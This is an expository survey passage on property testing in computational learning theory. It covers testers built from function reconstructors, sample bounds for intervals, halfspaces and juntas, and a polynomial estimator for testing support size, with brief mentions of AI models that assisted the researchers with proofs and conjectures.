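In *Testable Testing*, Chen and colleagues generalise the tester built from a proper learner by allowing a hypothesis that also needs continued access to f. They define a query simulator for a function g as a procedure that receives an input x, makes a limited number of queries to f and outputs g(x). A function reconstructor is an algorithm that examines f and produces such a simulator. With high probability, g must satisfy two conditions:

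- g is within ε of the class, whatever f is.
- If f is in the class and the assumption about the distribution holds, g is also within ε of f.

A proper learner is a function reconstructor whose simulator never queries f, because it has a complete description of g. In general, a function reconstructor does not have to produce a complete description of g, and g may lie slightly outside the class.

A function reconstructor can be turned into a tester in the same way as a proper learner, by comparing f with the reconstructed function g on O(1/ε) random inputs. Since g may lie slightly outside the class, the tester runs the reconstructor with accuracy ε/8, so any f that is ε-far from the class still differs from g on more than a 7ε/8 fraction of inputs. If the simulator makes k queries per input, the comparison takes O((k+1)/ε) queries.

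For conjunctions and the uniform distribution, the reconstructor uses Bshouty's search for relevant blocks. Let S be the set of variables in the blocks found, and let w be a fixed n-bit string. The simulator computes g(x) by querying f once, on the string that agrees with x on the variables in S and with w on all others. If f is a conjunction, g is probably within ε of f, and g is a conjunction of at most K literals, where K is O(log(1/ε)). For the conjunction of 20 variables, which is 1 on only about one input in a million, the search probably finds no block, in which case S is empty and g always equals f(w), which is almost certainly 0.

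If f is not a conjunction, g could be far from the class. The reconstructor therefore tests whether g is a conjunction of at most K literals, using a distribution-free tester that needs only Õ(K/ε) queries. If this tester rejects, the reconstructor replaces g with the constant 0, which is a conjunction, so the first condition holds for every f. The comparison between f and g then detects whether the constant 0 is far from f.

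The whole tester is distribution-robust and uses Õ(1/ε) random examples and queries. The same bound holds for decision lists, whereas a distribution-free tester for them needs at least about √n queries.

The search for blocks is adaptive. For conjunctions, Chen and colleagues also construct a non-adaptive tester, which chooses its Õ(1/ε²) queries without seeing earlier answers. The tester first checks whether f is close to a conjunction of at most k = ⌊log₂(4/ε)⌋ literals. The simulator then uses self-correction, computing the value of this conjunction at x from O(2^k) random queries to f. This works because two different k-juntas differ on at least a 2^(−k) fraction of inputs, so at most one of them is very close to f.

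Neither version of the tester has to identify the conjunction's literals, or even determine how many there are. The first simulator can evaluate the conjunction at any input, but only by querying f again, so unlike a proper learner's hypothesis, it can't be used once access to f ends.

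## Testing from random examples alone

Most of the query-efficient testers described so far choose their own inputs. A hospital that has only its patients' records cannot do this. With random examples alone, testing parity functions has no advantage over learning them, and Alon and colleagues found the same for polynomials of constant degree d modulo 2. Testing these polynomials takes on the order of 2^d queries, but with random examples both testing and learning take on the order of n^d. For other classes, testing keeps part of its advantage if the tester knows the distribution of the examples, but many of these classes lose it when the distribution is unknown.

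### Intervals and decision trees under a known distribution

A function on the numbers from 0 to 1 is a union of k intervals if it equals 1 on at most k intervals and 0 everywhere else. For example, a disease might be present when the level of some hormone lies in one of a few ranges. The class of these functions has VC dimension 2k, so a learner needs on the order of k examples. *Testing Problems with Sub-Learning Sample Complexity* (Kearns and Ron, 1998) showed that about √k examples are enough for a tester under the uniform distribution.

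Their guarantee was weaker than the usual one. The tester had to accept unions of k intervals, but it only had to reject functions ε-far from every union of k/ε intervals. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, acceptance shows only that f is probably close to a union of 1,000 intervals, and learning with that larger class takes about ten times as many examples.

Balcan, Blais and colleagues (2012), in *Active Property Testing*, obtained the usual guarantee by comparing nearby points. Their test picks a random x, and then a random y within distance δ of x. If f is a union of k intervals, f(x) and f(y) can differ only if one of the at most 2k endpoints lies between x and y. Each endpoint lies between them with probability at most δ/2, so the values differ with probability at most kδ. Conversely, the main lemma shows that for δ = ε²/(32k), any function whose values at x and y differ with probability at most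 kδ(1 + ε/4) is within ε of some union of k intervals.

The proof of the converse averages f over a window around each point. It then defines a new function g that is 0 where the average is close to 0 and 1 where the average is close to 1. At every other point, g has the same value as at the nearest point to the left where the average is close to 0 or 1. The function g is within ε/2 of f and is a union of at most k(1 + ε/4) intervals. Deleting the shortest kε/4 of them leaves at most k intervals and changes g on less than an ε/4 fraction of inputs.

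The tester therefore estimates how often the values differ. It has to distinguish a probability of ε²/32 from one that is larger by a factor of 1 + ε/4, which takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ close pairs. The number of intervals, k, affects only how many examples the tester needs to find these pairs. Among m random examples there are about m²/2 pairs, each within δ with probability about 2δ, so the first close pair appears after roughly 1/√δ examples, which is proportional to √k/ε. The tester uses O(√k/ε⁵) examples in all. Ignoring constants, this is smaller than a learner's k/ε only if k exceeds 1/ε⁸, which is a hundred million for ε = 0.1.

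Kearns and Ron also proved that about √k examples are necessary. If the range from 0 to 1 is cut into 2k equal cells and a coin toss decides the value of f on each cell, f is always a union of at most k intervals. With many more cells, f is almost always far from every such union. But among √k examples, the chance that any two share one of the 2k cells is at most 1/4. If no two share a cell, the labels are independent coin tosses in both cases, so a tester can't use them to tell the cases apart.

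Kearns and Ron used Õ(√k) uniform examples to test decision trees of size k that take a fixed number of inputs between 0 and 1. They had a similar result for a special class of neural networks with k hidden units. The guarantee for trees is again weak, because the tester only has to reject functions that are far from every tree of some larger size. According to Blais and colleagues, Ω(√k) examples are necessary, and in 2020 nobody knew how many the usual guarantee requires.

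### Paying only for labels

Unlabelled inputs are often much easier to obtain than labels. A hospital may have a million patient records on file but need an expensive examination to find out whether any one patient has a disease. Balcan and colleagues therefore proposed active testing, in which the tester draws a polynomial number of unlabelled inputs and then requests the value of f on some of them. The tester cannot make up its own inputs. When researchers let a learner make up images of handwritten digits, the results were poor because very few arrangements of pixels look like a digit.

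In this model, testing unions of intervals takes only O(1/ε⁴) labels, because the tester requests labels only for pairs of points that are close together. The tester works even when the distribution is unknown, because it measures the distance between two points by the probability that an input falls between them, which it can estimate by counting unlabelled inputs.

Active testing can greatly reduce the number of labels needed for other classes too. Suppose the inputs fall into N clusters, and the property is that f is constant on each cluster. An active tester can request labels for inputs from the same cluster, so O(1/ε) labels are enough. A tester that must label every random example it draws needs Ω(√N/ε) labels, because in the worst case the examples give no information until two of them come from the same small cluster.

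Alon and colleagues proved that active testing of parity functions takes Θ(n/log n) labels, only a logarithmic factor fewer than the roughly n needed when testing from random examples alone. If a set of inputs adds up to zero, a parity function's values on them must too, so the tester looks for such sets in its sample. Among n² random inputs, there are enough subsets of about n/log n inputs for some to add up to zero, but much smaller subsets almost never do.

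Even testing whether a function copies a single bit of its input takes Ω(log n) labeled random examples, although O(1/ε) queries are enough. Across q random inputs, each of the n bits takes a sequence of q values. If q is below half of log₂ n, all 2^q possible sequences occur about equally often among the n bits, so the labels produced by a randomly chosen bit look like coin tosses.

Balcan and colleagues also defined a testing dimension, which determines, up to a constant factor, how many random examples a tester needs under any one known distribution. When the tester only has to distinguish members of the class from random functions, this dimension is the largest q for which some fixed collection of members produces all 2^q labellings about equally often on a typical sample of q inputs. This condition is much stronger than the one for the VC dimension, where each labelling only has to occur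 once, on a single well-chosen sample.

Any labelling of 2k points can be fitted by some union of k intervals, but no fixed collection of such unions produces all the labellings about equally often on typical samples much larger than √k. A tester can therefore reject even when some union of k intervals fits every label it has seen. Both the collection and the typical samples depend on the distribution of the examples, so this dimension gives no formula for distribution-free testing.

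### Lower VC dimension

When the distribution is unknown, testing for unions of k intervals takes Ω(k/log k) random examples, nearly as many as learning. The bound also applies to the number of inputs an active tester must draw, though it needs labels for only a few of them. Blais and colleagues derived this bound and similar ones for other classes from a single theorem.

The VC dimension alone cannot give such a theorem, because the class of functions that equal 1 whenever x1 = 1 is easy to test despite its large VC dimension. Blais and colleagues therefore combined the VC dimension with a stricter quantity. For a set S of inputs, VC_S is the size of the largest subset of S on which the class realises every labelling. The lower VC dimension, LVC_S, is the largest r such that the class realises every labelling on every subset of S of size r.

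The theorem says that there is a constant C with the following property. If some set S satisfies

|S| > 5·VC_S and LVC_S ≥ C·VC_S^(3/4)·√(log VC_S),

then for every small enough ε,

m_test(H, ε) = Ω(LVC_S²/(VC_S·log VC_S)).

If the two dimensions are equal, the bound is VC_S/log VC_S. If LVC_S is only VC_S^0.9, it is about VC_S^0.8.

For unions of k intervals, both dimensions are 2k on any set of more than 2k points. Any 2k points can be split into k pairs of neighbours, and one interval per pair is enough to pick out the points labelled 1. With 2k + 1 points, alternating labels that begin with 1 would need k + 1 intervals.

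Other classes require a careful choice of S. A halfspace labels a point according to which side of a hyperplane it lies on. Over all points in n-dimensional space, the lower VC dimension of halfspaces is only 2, because no halfspace can separate the middle of three points on a line from the other two. But if S is a large set of points in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the VC dimension and the lower VC dimension are both n + 1.

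No choice of S works for the class of functions that equal 1 whenever x1 = 1. If S contains an input with x1 = 1, every function in the class equals 1 there, so LVC_S is 0. If S contains no such input, the class realises every labelling of S, so VC_S equals |S| and S is too small. A similar problem arises for monotone functions. If S contains two inputs of which one lies below the other, LVC_S is at most 1. If S contains no such pair, every labelling of S is monotone, so VC_S again equals |S|. Blais and colleagues found that monotone functions and juntas have distribution-free testers that use only VC^c random examples, for constants c < 1.

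### Random labels on small and large supports

The proof reduces a problem about distributions to testing. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. Suppose there are N possible outcomes, and each one in the support has probability at least 1/N. The problem is to decide whether the support contains at most αN outcomes or at least βN, where α < β are constants between 0 and 1. Gregory and Paul Valiant proved a lower bound of Ω(N/log N) samples for some pairs of constants, and Yihong Wu and Pengkun Yang extended it in 2019 to the wider range the theorem needs.

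A distribution-free tester for a class H can solve this problem:

1. Take a set S of N inputs, match each outcome with one of them, and toss a coin for the label of each input.
2. Replace each sample by the matching input and its label, and pass this example to the tester.
3. Answer "small" if the tester accepts and "large" if it rejects.

If the support has at most LVC_S points, some member of H agrees with all the labels. The tester then receives the same examples it would if that member had labeled them, so it must accept with high probability. If the support is several times larger than VC_S, the random labels are almost certainly far from every member, so the tester must reject.

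The claim about large supports follows from the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, by which a class with VC dimension v realises at most (em/v)^v of the 2^m labellings of m ≥ v points, where e ≈ 2.718. Halfspaces in 20 dimensions have VC dimension 21, so they realise at most about 6·10^23 of the 4·10^31 labellings of 105 points. At most about 0.3 percent of all labellings differ from one of these on three or fewer points. If the 105 labels are random, every halfspace is therefore wrong on at least four of them with probability above 99 percent. By contrast, any labelling of 21 points in general position has a halfspace that fits it.

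Since the labels are coin tosses, only repetitions among the inputs carry information about the size of the support. If the distribution were uniform on its support, counting pairs of equal samples would reveal the size after about √N samples. But non-uniform probabilities can hide the difference. For example, two samples are equal with probability 0.002 under both the uniform distribution over 500 outcomes and a distribution over 1,000 outcomes, of which 200 have probability 0.003 and 800 have probability 0.0005. Three samples are all equal with probability 4·10^(−6) under the first and 5.5·10^(−6) under the second, but such triples are much rarer than pairs. Matching the frequencies of larger groups of equal samples, up to groups of about log N, raises the number of samples needed to the order of N/log N.

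For constant ε, the theorem gives the following lower bounds for distribution-free testing from random examples:

| Class | Examples needed for testing | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Unions of k intervals | Ω(k/log k) | 2k |
| Halfspaces in n dimensions | Ω(n/log n) | n + 1 |
| Intersections of k halfspaces in n dimensions | Ω(nk/log(nk)) | Θ(nk·log k) |
| Decision trees of size k over n real numbers | Ω(k/log k) | Ω(k) |
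| Decision trees of size k over {0,1}^n | Ω(k/(log k·log log k)) | Ω(k) and O(k·log n) |

For constant ε, the number of examples a tester needs is at most a constant times the VC dimension, so for intervals and halfspaces it is now known up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem cannot be strengthened to remove this factor for every class, because for some classes, such as the functions that equal 1 on at most k inputs, a tester needs fewer examples than this upper bound by a factor of log k.

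The reduction does not cover every tester that makes queries. On a small support, f agrees with some member of H but may not belong to H, and a query outside the support could reveal this. The bound still applies to testers that make queries if they must also accept functions at distance zero from the class. Blais and colleagues give a class for which this extra requirement raises the number of queries from O(1/ε²) to nearly the size of the domain.

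### Halfspaces under a Gaussian distribution

Researchers have studied halfspaces under more kinds of access than almost any other class. For constant ε, learning a halfspace takes on the order of n values in every case below.

| Access to f and the distribution | Cost of testing halfspaces |
|---|---|
| Queries, standard Gaussian | poly(1/ε) |
| Random examples, standard Gaussian | √n, up to logarithmic factors |
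| Queries, distribution-robust for the Gaussian | O(n^(2/3)·poly(1/ε)) |
| Random examples, distribution-robust for the Gaussian | Ω(n^(2/3)) |
| Queries, distribution-free | n, up to logarithmic factors |
| Random examples, distribution-free | Θ((n + log(1/δ))/ε) |

Under the standard Gaussian, the n coordinates of a point are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let f have the values 1 and −1, and let ⟨x, y⟩ be the inner product of two independent random points. The testers estimate

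ρ(f) = E[f(x)·f(y)·⟨x, y⟩],

which is the squared length of the average of f(x)·x. Among functions with the same average value, halfspaces have the largest ρ, and any function that comes close enough to this maximum is close to a halfspace. For a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, ρ is 2/π, or about 0.64. For the sign of x1·x2, which is far from every halfspace, it is 0.

Kevin Matulef and others showed in 2010 how to test halfspaces with poly(1/ε) queries, regardless of n. A tester with queries can choose slightly correlated points x and y, and estimate ρ from how often f takes the same value on both. Matulef and others also gave a halfspace tester for the uniform distribution over {1, −1}^n. Restricting the class can make testing harder. *Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (Harms, 2018) cites a lower bound of Ω(log n) queries for testing halfspaces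 whose weights are all 1 or −1.

With random examples, x and y are independent and ⟨x, y⟩ is typically about √n in size, so a single pair gives a very noisy estimate. For n = 10,000 the typical size is 100, and reducing the noise to 0.1 takes about a million pairs. If the pairs are independent, that requires two million examples. In general, independent pairs require on the order of n examples, which is no better than learning. Balcan and colleagues instead average over all pairs within one sample, so 1,415 examples give a million pairs. Pairs that share an example are not independent, but this adds little noise because, for a typical fixed y, the average of f(x)·f(y)·⟨x, y⟩ over all x is at most about 1 in size.

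This tester uses O(√(n·log n)) examples for constant ε, and Balcan and colleagues proved that no tester using only random examples can improve on √n by more than a logarithmic factor. Active testing needs at least about n^(1/3) labels, so it can help only a little. Harms later found a tester that uses Õ(√n) examples under an unknown distribution, provided it is the same in every direction.

### A small change in the distribution

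Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*, showed that the √n bound depends on this symmetry. Suppose the distribution is Gaussian, but its standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1 in one unknown direction. For a halfspace whose boundary is perpendicular to this direction, the extra spread raises ρ above 0.64. Adding random noise to the labels can bring ρ back to 0.64. With this much noise, even the best halfspace is wrong on about 14 percent of inputs, yet ρ has exactly the value that a tester for the standard Gaussian checks for.

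Detecting the extra spread takes on the order of n examples. Chen and colleagues proved that with far fewer than n^(2/3) examples, a tester cannot distinguish the noisy labels under the altered distribution from a true halfspace under the standard Gaussian. Testing halfspaces therefore takes Ω(n^(2/3)) examples if the variance may differ between directions, even by an arbitrarily small constant. The same bound holds for distribution-robust testers that receive only random examples.

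With queries, Chen and colleagues constructed a distribution-robust tester that makes O(n^(2/3)·poly(1/ε)) of them. It measures the distance from a point y to the boundary of the supposed halfspace in two ways, which are simplest for a boundary through the origin:

- Average f(x)·x over Gaussian points x. For a halfspace, this vector is at right angles to the boundary, so projecting y onto it gives the distance.
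- Add random Gaussian steps to y and count how often the label stays the same. If it does so 84 percent of the time, the boundary of a halfspace must be at distance 1.

For a halfspace, the two distances agree at every point. If f is ε-far from every halfspace under the true distribution D, the mean squared difference between the two distances over D is Ω(ε³), as long as few points appear to lie very near the boundary, which the tester checks separately. The tester also rejects if D produces too many points that would be very unusual for a Gaussian, such as points much farther than √n from the origin, because these could ruin the estimate. A general construction then converts this picky tester into a robust one.

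The exponent 2/3 comes from the projection. An estimate of the average vector from m points has length about √(n/m), mostly because of error. To estimate a squared distance, the tester multiplies the projections of a point y onto two such estimates, and the product has size about n/m. Averaging this product over m points y gives an estimate with variance about n²/m³, which is constant when m is n^(2/3).

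The full bound is O(n^(2/3)/ε^38), and Chen and colleagues did not try to reduce the power of 1/ε. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.1 the bound is below a learner's n/ε only when n exceeds 10^111. The result matters for its dependence on n, and the two bounds for robust testing may not be final. Chen and colleagues gave a draft of their paper to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and asked for improvements. The resulting claims, which they have not verified and list as conjectures, are that robust testing takes Θ(log n) adaptive queries, at most O(√n) non-adaptive queries, or Ω(n) random examples.

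Without any assumption about the distribution, testing halfspaces is almost as hard as learning them, even with queries. Dana Glasner and Rocco Servedio showed in 2007 that distribution-free testing takes at least about n^(1/5) queries. *Distribution-free Testing for Halfspaces (Almost) Requires PAC Learning* (Chen and Patel, 2022) raised this bound to n, up to logarithmic factors.

### Halfspaces under an unknown distribution

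For random examples, Chen and colleagues removed the last logarithmic factor in *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples*. They proved that testing halfspaces with error probability δ takes

Θ((n + log(1/δ))/ε)

examples, the same as learning them. The upper bound is the one given earlier for the consistency tester, with the size of minimal certificates taken from Kirchberger's theorem. This theorem states that if no halfspace fits a finite set of labelled points, then no halfspace fits some n + 2 of them.

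The logarithmic factor matters because every labeling of n + 1 points in general position fits some halfspace. A tester with only n/log n examples would therefore have to reject labels that fit a halfspace, as the Gaussian tester does. The older bound of Ω(n/log n) left open whether a tester could do this under an unknown distribution.

The new lower bound uses inputs that contain their own labels in a locked form. The key is a vector a of n random numbers, each between 0 and n³. To produce an example:

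1. Draw a random vector x of n entries, each 1 or −1, and a random label b, also 1 or −1.
2. Compute the whole number ⌊⟨a, x⟩⌋ + b, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.
3. Let the input be x followed by this number, written with about 10·log n further entries of 1 or −1.

For example, let n = 3, a = (2.6, 0.7, 1.9) and x = (1, −1, 1). Then ⟨a, x⟩ is 3.8, which rounds down to 3. The number in the input is 4 if b = 1 and 2 if b = −1.

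A halfspace can recover the label by subtracting ⟨a, x⟩ from this number. In the example, 4 − 3.8 is positive and 2 − 3.8 is negative. This works for every x because b is 1 or −1 and rounding down changes ⟨a, x⟩ by less than 1, so the difference has the same sign as b. The difference is a weighted sum of the input's entries, with weights that depend on a, so its sign is a halfspace.

In the case that the tester should reject, the number in the input contains a second coin toss b′ instead of b. The label b then has nothing to do with the input, and every halfspace is wrong about half the time. (Strictly, f must give the same label whenever an input recurs, but repeated inputs are so rare that this makes no difference.)

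To show that a tester cannot distinguish the two cases, Chen and colleagues use a coupling, which generates data for both cases together so that they almost always coincide. Suppose the tester sees m examples, where m is much smaller than n. Start with data from the first case, with key a, vectors x_i and labels b_i, and toss new coins b′_i. Now look for a vector Δ with

⟨Δ, x_i⟩ = b_i − b′_i for i = 1, ..., m.

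These are m linear equations in n unknowns, and the random vectors x_i are almost certainly linearly independent, so a solution exists. The right-hand sides are whole numbers, which pass through the rounding unchanged. Therefore

⌊⟨a + Δ, x_i⟩⌋ + b′_i = ⌊⟨a, x_i⟩⌋ + b_i.

With the key a + Δ and the coins b′_i, the second case produces exactly the same inputs and labels as the first. In the example, if b = 1 and b′ = −1, we can take Δ = (2/3, −2/3, 2/3). This raises the inner product from 3.8 to 5.8, and 5 − 1 is again 4.

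The new key must also be distributed like a random key. With high probability, the entries of the smallest solution Δ are at most a constant, while the entries of the key range up to n³, so adding Δ moves the key out of its range with probability O(1/n²). The two cases produce the same data except with a probability that goes to 0 as n grows, so the tester accepts with almost the same probability in both. The argument fails with many more than n examples, because there are then more equations than unknowns and usually no solution.

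Two standard steps add the dependence on ε and δ. If a single uninformative input has probability 1 − ε, only an ε fraction of the examples can help, which multiplies the bound by 1/ε. The log(1/δ) term comes from distinguishing the function x1, which is a halfspace, from the product x1·x2, which is not.

Chen and colleagues found this proof with the help of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, whose errors they corrected over several rounds. When another of the researchers repeated the process, the model did not produce the proof again. They also give a proof of their own, but it works only for inputs that are vectors of real numbers.

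The construction would fail if the tester were given the distribution. Only two numbers, ⌊⟨a, x⟩⌋ − 1 and ⌊⟨a, x⟩⌋ + 1, can follow a given x. A tester that had both could determine which coin toss the input contains, compare it with the label, and distinguish the two cases from a handful of examples. Without the distribution, the tester gets only one of the two numbers for each x, since the same x almost never occurs twice.

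## How much a tester must find out: juntas and support size

With random examples from an unknown distribution, testing halfspaces takes as many examples as learning them. Testing k-juntas takes far fewer examples than learning them, because the tester does not have to determine how the function depends on its relevant variables. But Beretta and colleagues proved that it still takes as many examples, up to a constant factor, as identifying those variables. By contrast, testing whether a function equals 1 on at most k points takes fewer examples than learning the function, or even learning how the probability is divided among the points.

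### Finding the relevant variables

Beretta and colleagues call the task of finding the variables "feature selection". A feature selector receives random examples of a k-junta f and must output a set T of k variables such that some function of these variables alone is within ε of f. These need not be the variables that define f. For example, if two items in the patients' files always have the same value, either can replace the other.

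A brute-force algorithm can solve both tasks:

1. Draw m random examples.
2. Go through all sets T of k variables. Rule out T if two examples agree on every variable in T but have different labels.
3. If some set remains, output it (for feature selection) or accept (for testing). If none remains, reject.

Two such examples are a conflict for T and prove that f does not depend on T alone. For instance, two patients may agree on all 20 items in T even though only one has the disease. If the sample contains no conflict for T, some junta on T fits all the labels, so this is the consistency tester described earlier, applied to juntas.

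Under an unknown distribution, testing k-juntas and k-feature selection both take

Θ((1/ε)·(√(2^k·log C(n,k)) + log C(n,k)))

examples, and the brute-force algorithm is optimal for both, up to a constant factor. Learning f takes on the order of (2^k + log C(n,k))/ε examples. For n = 1,000, leaving out constants and the factor 1/ε and using natural logarithms, the formulas give these numbers:

| k | Testing, or finding the variables | Learning the function |
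|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 62 |
| 10 | 289 | 1,078 |
| 20 | about 10,100 | about 1,050,000 |

For k = 20, there are about 3.4·10^41 possible sets of variables, a number whose natural logarithm is 95.6. The formula for testing gives √(2^20·95.6) + 95.6, while almost all of the learner's number comes from the 2^20 rows of the function's table. With k = 5 the table has only 32 rows, so a learner that has found the variables has little left to do.

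### Collisions and a union bound

We can see why this many examples are enough by sorting them, for a single set T, into a table with one row for each of the 2^k settings of the variables in T. Each row has a cell for label 0 and a cell for label 1. The junta on T closest to f gives each row its more probable label, so its distance from f is the total probability of the less probable cells, which is above ε if f is ε-far from the k-juntas. A conflict occurs when both cells of some row contain an example.

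The proof splits the sample into two halves of m examples each. About εm examples from the first half fall into less probable cells. When m is not too large, the cells they hit have a total probability of at least the order of ε²m/2^k. The opposite cells are at least as probable, so each example in the second half creates a conflict with at least this probability. The chance that none does is at most

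e^(−c·ε²m²/2^k)

for some constant c. The algorithm needs a conflict for every one of the C(n,k) sets, and by the union bound it is enough if each set fails with probability well below 1/C(n,k). Solving for m gives the term √(2^k·log C(n,k))/ε. For larger m, the first half covers a constant fraction of the less probable cells, measured by probability, and the same calculation gives the term log(C(n,k))/ε.

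The exponent contains m² because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. With k = 20, reducing the failure probability for one set from a constant to 1 in 10^42 therefore multiplies the number of examples by about 10. Repeating a test independently to reach the same probability would multiply the number of examples by nearly 100.

A sample of 20,200 uniform examples of a random function f on 1,000 bits contains about 204 million pairs. Each pair is a conflict for a given set of 20 variables with probability 1/2^21, so the set has 97 conflicts on average, and the chance that it has none is about e^(−97.3). Multiplying by the number of such sets bounds the chance that any of them has no conflict at about 0.19, so the brute-force tester rejects with probability above 80 percent. If f is a 20-junta instead, the same sample covers at most 2 percent of the rows in its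 table, so learning f takes much more data.

The algorithm saves examples but not time, since it goes through all 3.4·10^41 sets. Beretta and colleagues point out that an earlier result rules out distribution-free junta testers running in time n^(k−γ), for any constant γ > 0, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. An algorithm by Gregory Valiant learns k-juntas under the uniform distribution in time n^(0.6k).

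### Balls and bins

With half as many examples, about 10^31 sets of 20 variables would have no conflict on average, so the brute-force tester would accept the random function. It was less clear whether a better tester would also fail to reject it. The best earlier lower bound, by Alon and colleagues, was of order √(2^k) + log C(n,k), or 1,120 examples for n = 1,000 and k = 20. The first term applies even to a tester that already knows which k variables to check. Such a tester still needs two examples that agree on all k variables, and far fewer than √(2^k) uniform examples probably contain no such pair.

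This did not rule out a tester that uses, say, 3,000 examples. Such a tester would have to work without finding the variables, perhaps by using correlations between different sets. Beretta and colleagues could rule it out only with a lower bound that is tight up to a constant factor.

Their proof fixes a sample of m uniform inputs and treats each k-junta as a ball. The ball's bin is the string of m labels that the junta gives to the sample, so there are 2^m bins. If the balls spread almost evenly over the bins, the labels of a randomly chosen junta look like m coin tosses. A tester then cannot distinguish the junta from a random function, which is almost always far from every k-junta.

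For the balls to spread evenly, it is enough that they meet two conditions:

- If two balls land in the same bin, it is equally likely to be any of the bins.
- Two randomly chosen balls land in the same bin with probability barely above 1/2^m.

Balanced juntas, which take the values 0 and 1 equally often, always meet the first condition, but whether they meet the second depends on which juntas one uses. Parities of k variables are the simplest choice, because two different parities agree on a random input with probability exactly 1/2. But there are only C(n,k) of them, too few to fill the bins once m exceeds log C(n,k), so they give only the smaller term of the bound. Using all balanced functions on n/k disjoint sets of variables gives √(2^k·log n).

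The full bound requires all balanced functions on all sets of k variables. Two juntas whose sets overlap can agree more often than chance, and most of the proof deals with this effect, showing that it becomes serious only for large overlaps, which are rare. With n = 1,000 and k = 20, fewer than one pair of sets in a thousand shares four or more variables.

The same argument applies to feature selection. Suppose f is a random balanced junta on 2n variables, and the variables it depends on all lie in the first half or all in the second. If the labels look like coin tosses in both cases, no algorithm can tell which half f depends on.

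For constant ε, the bound holds even if the tester knows that the distribution is uniform. Knowing the distribution therefore saves at most a constant factor for juntas, but it saves much more for halfspaces and unions of intervals. The factor 1/ε comes from making most examples uninformative, as in the bound for halfspaces. Here, f is 0 unless an added bit equals 1, which happens with probability about ε.

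### Equal cost without a reduction

The theorem implies that if a junta tester can decide from a given number of examples, the brute-force algorithm can find suitable variables from at most a constant times as many. The theorem compares only the numbers of examples, so it does not imply that every junta tester finds such variables, or that one could extract them from the tester's yes-or-no answer.

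The standard construction of a tester from a learner does not connect the two tasks either, because it needs a hypothesis that predicts labels and a feature selector outputs only a set of variables. Checking that set requires examples that agree on all k variables, and finding these can take on the order of √(2^k)/ε examples. Beretta and colleagues therefore proved a separate lower bound for each task and showed that the brute-force algorithm matches both.

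The number of queries needed to identify the variables grows with n, while the number needed for testing does not.

### Functions with few ones

Now let the class consist of the functions that equal 1 on at most k points. Its VC dimension is k, and proper learning takes on the order of k/ε examples. The brute-force tester rejects only when it has seen more than k different points with the label 1, and it also needs on the order of k/ε examples. But for this class it is not optimal. *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* gives a two-sided tester that uses

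O((k/(ε·log k))·log(1/ε))

examples, within a factor log(1/ε) of the best known lower bound.

The paper works with a closely related problem about distributions, which it illustrates with fish. A collector with k jars wants a specimen of every species in a lake. She needs to distinguish a lake with at most k species from one in which every set of k species leaves out more than an ε fraction of the fish. This problem is called testing the support size of a distribution.

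A function tester solves this problem if every sample is labelled 1. Conversely, a distribution tester can test a function f if one replaces every example labelled 0 with a fixed point z where f(z) = 1, so that all the samples lie where f equals 1. Finding z takes O(1/ε) extra examples. If none of them is labelled 1, the tester can accept, because f is probably close to the constant 0.

An earlier tester by Goldreich and Ron learned the distribution's histogram, which for the lake is the list of the species' shares without their names. This takes on the order of k/(ε²·log k) samples for k species, so the new tester improves the dependence on ε. The earlier tester also needed a promise that f equals 1 only within a known set of 2k points.

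| Task | Examples or samples |
|---|---|
| Learn the function | Θ(k/ε) |
| Learn the histogram of a distribution over k outcomes | Θ(k/(ε²·log k)) |
| Test whether there are at most k ones | O(k·log(1/ε)/(ε·log k)), at least Ω(k/(ε·log k)) |

### Counting species with a polynomial

The tester computes a number that is unlikely to be much larger than the true number of species, and that exceeds k by a clear margin when the distribution is ε-far. It cannot estimate the true number, because the lake may contain any number of species too rare to appear in a sample.

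To do this, it gives each species a weight that depends only on how often the species appears in the sample, and adds up the weights. If every species seen has weight 1, the total is the number of species in the sample. A species that appears t times on average is missing with probability about e^(−t), so it contributes only 1 − e^(−t) on average. If species seen up to d times can have other weights, the average contribution becomes

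1 + e^(−t)·P(t),

where P can be any polynomial of degree at most d with P(0) = −1.

Ideally, P(t) would be 0 for every t > 0, but no polynomial can jump from −1 to 0. The tester uses a Chebyshev polynomial, shifted and scaled so that it equals −1 at t = 0 and stays as close to 0 as its degree allows over a chosen range of t. Above this range P grows, but e^(−t) shrinks fast enough to compensate.

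A polynomial of degree 2 for the range from 0.5 to 3.5, P(t) = −1 + (32/23)·t − (8/23)·t², already shows the effect. It gives weight 2.39 to a species seen once, 0.30 to one seen twice, and 1 to any seen more often.

| Average number of appearances t | Contribution when every species seen counts as 1 | Contribution with the polynomial's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
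| 1 | 0.63 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A species seen once counts more than double because it makes up for similar species that the sample missed.

With a higher degree, the contributions within and above the range come within ε/20 of 1. Below the range they lie between 0 and 1, so with at most k species the expected total is at most (1 + ε/4)·k. For the case in which any k species leave out more than an ε fraction of the fish, let the range begin at species that make up a share ℓ = ε/(20k) of the population. A rarer species with share p contributes at least about p/ℓ, because the curve of contributions bends downwards. There are then two possibilities:

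- The rarer species together make up more than ε/10 of the fish. They contribute at least about (ε/10)/ℓ = 2k, however many species share this part of the population.
- They make up at most ε/10. The species with share at least ℓ, apart from the k most common, then make up more than 9ε/10. Each has a share of at most 1/k, so there are more than 0.9εk of them. Together with the k most common, they contribute nearly (1 + 0.9ε)·k.

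In both cases, the expected total is above (1 + 3ε/4)·k. The tester accepts if the observed total is below (1 + ε/2)·k.

The factor log k in the denominator comes from the degree of the polynomial. A polynomial of higher degree can cover a wider range, so the tester can count species that it expects to see much less than once. However, the weights and the resulting noise can grow exponentially with the degree, so the degree has to stay at about log k. This argument gives a bound with a factor of log²(1/ε), and a more careful choice of ℓ reduces this to log(1/ε). Removing the remaining logarithm would probably take a different kind of estimator, since the proof does not allow a better choice of ℓ.

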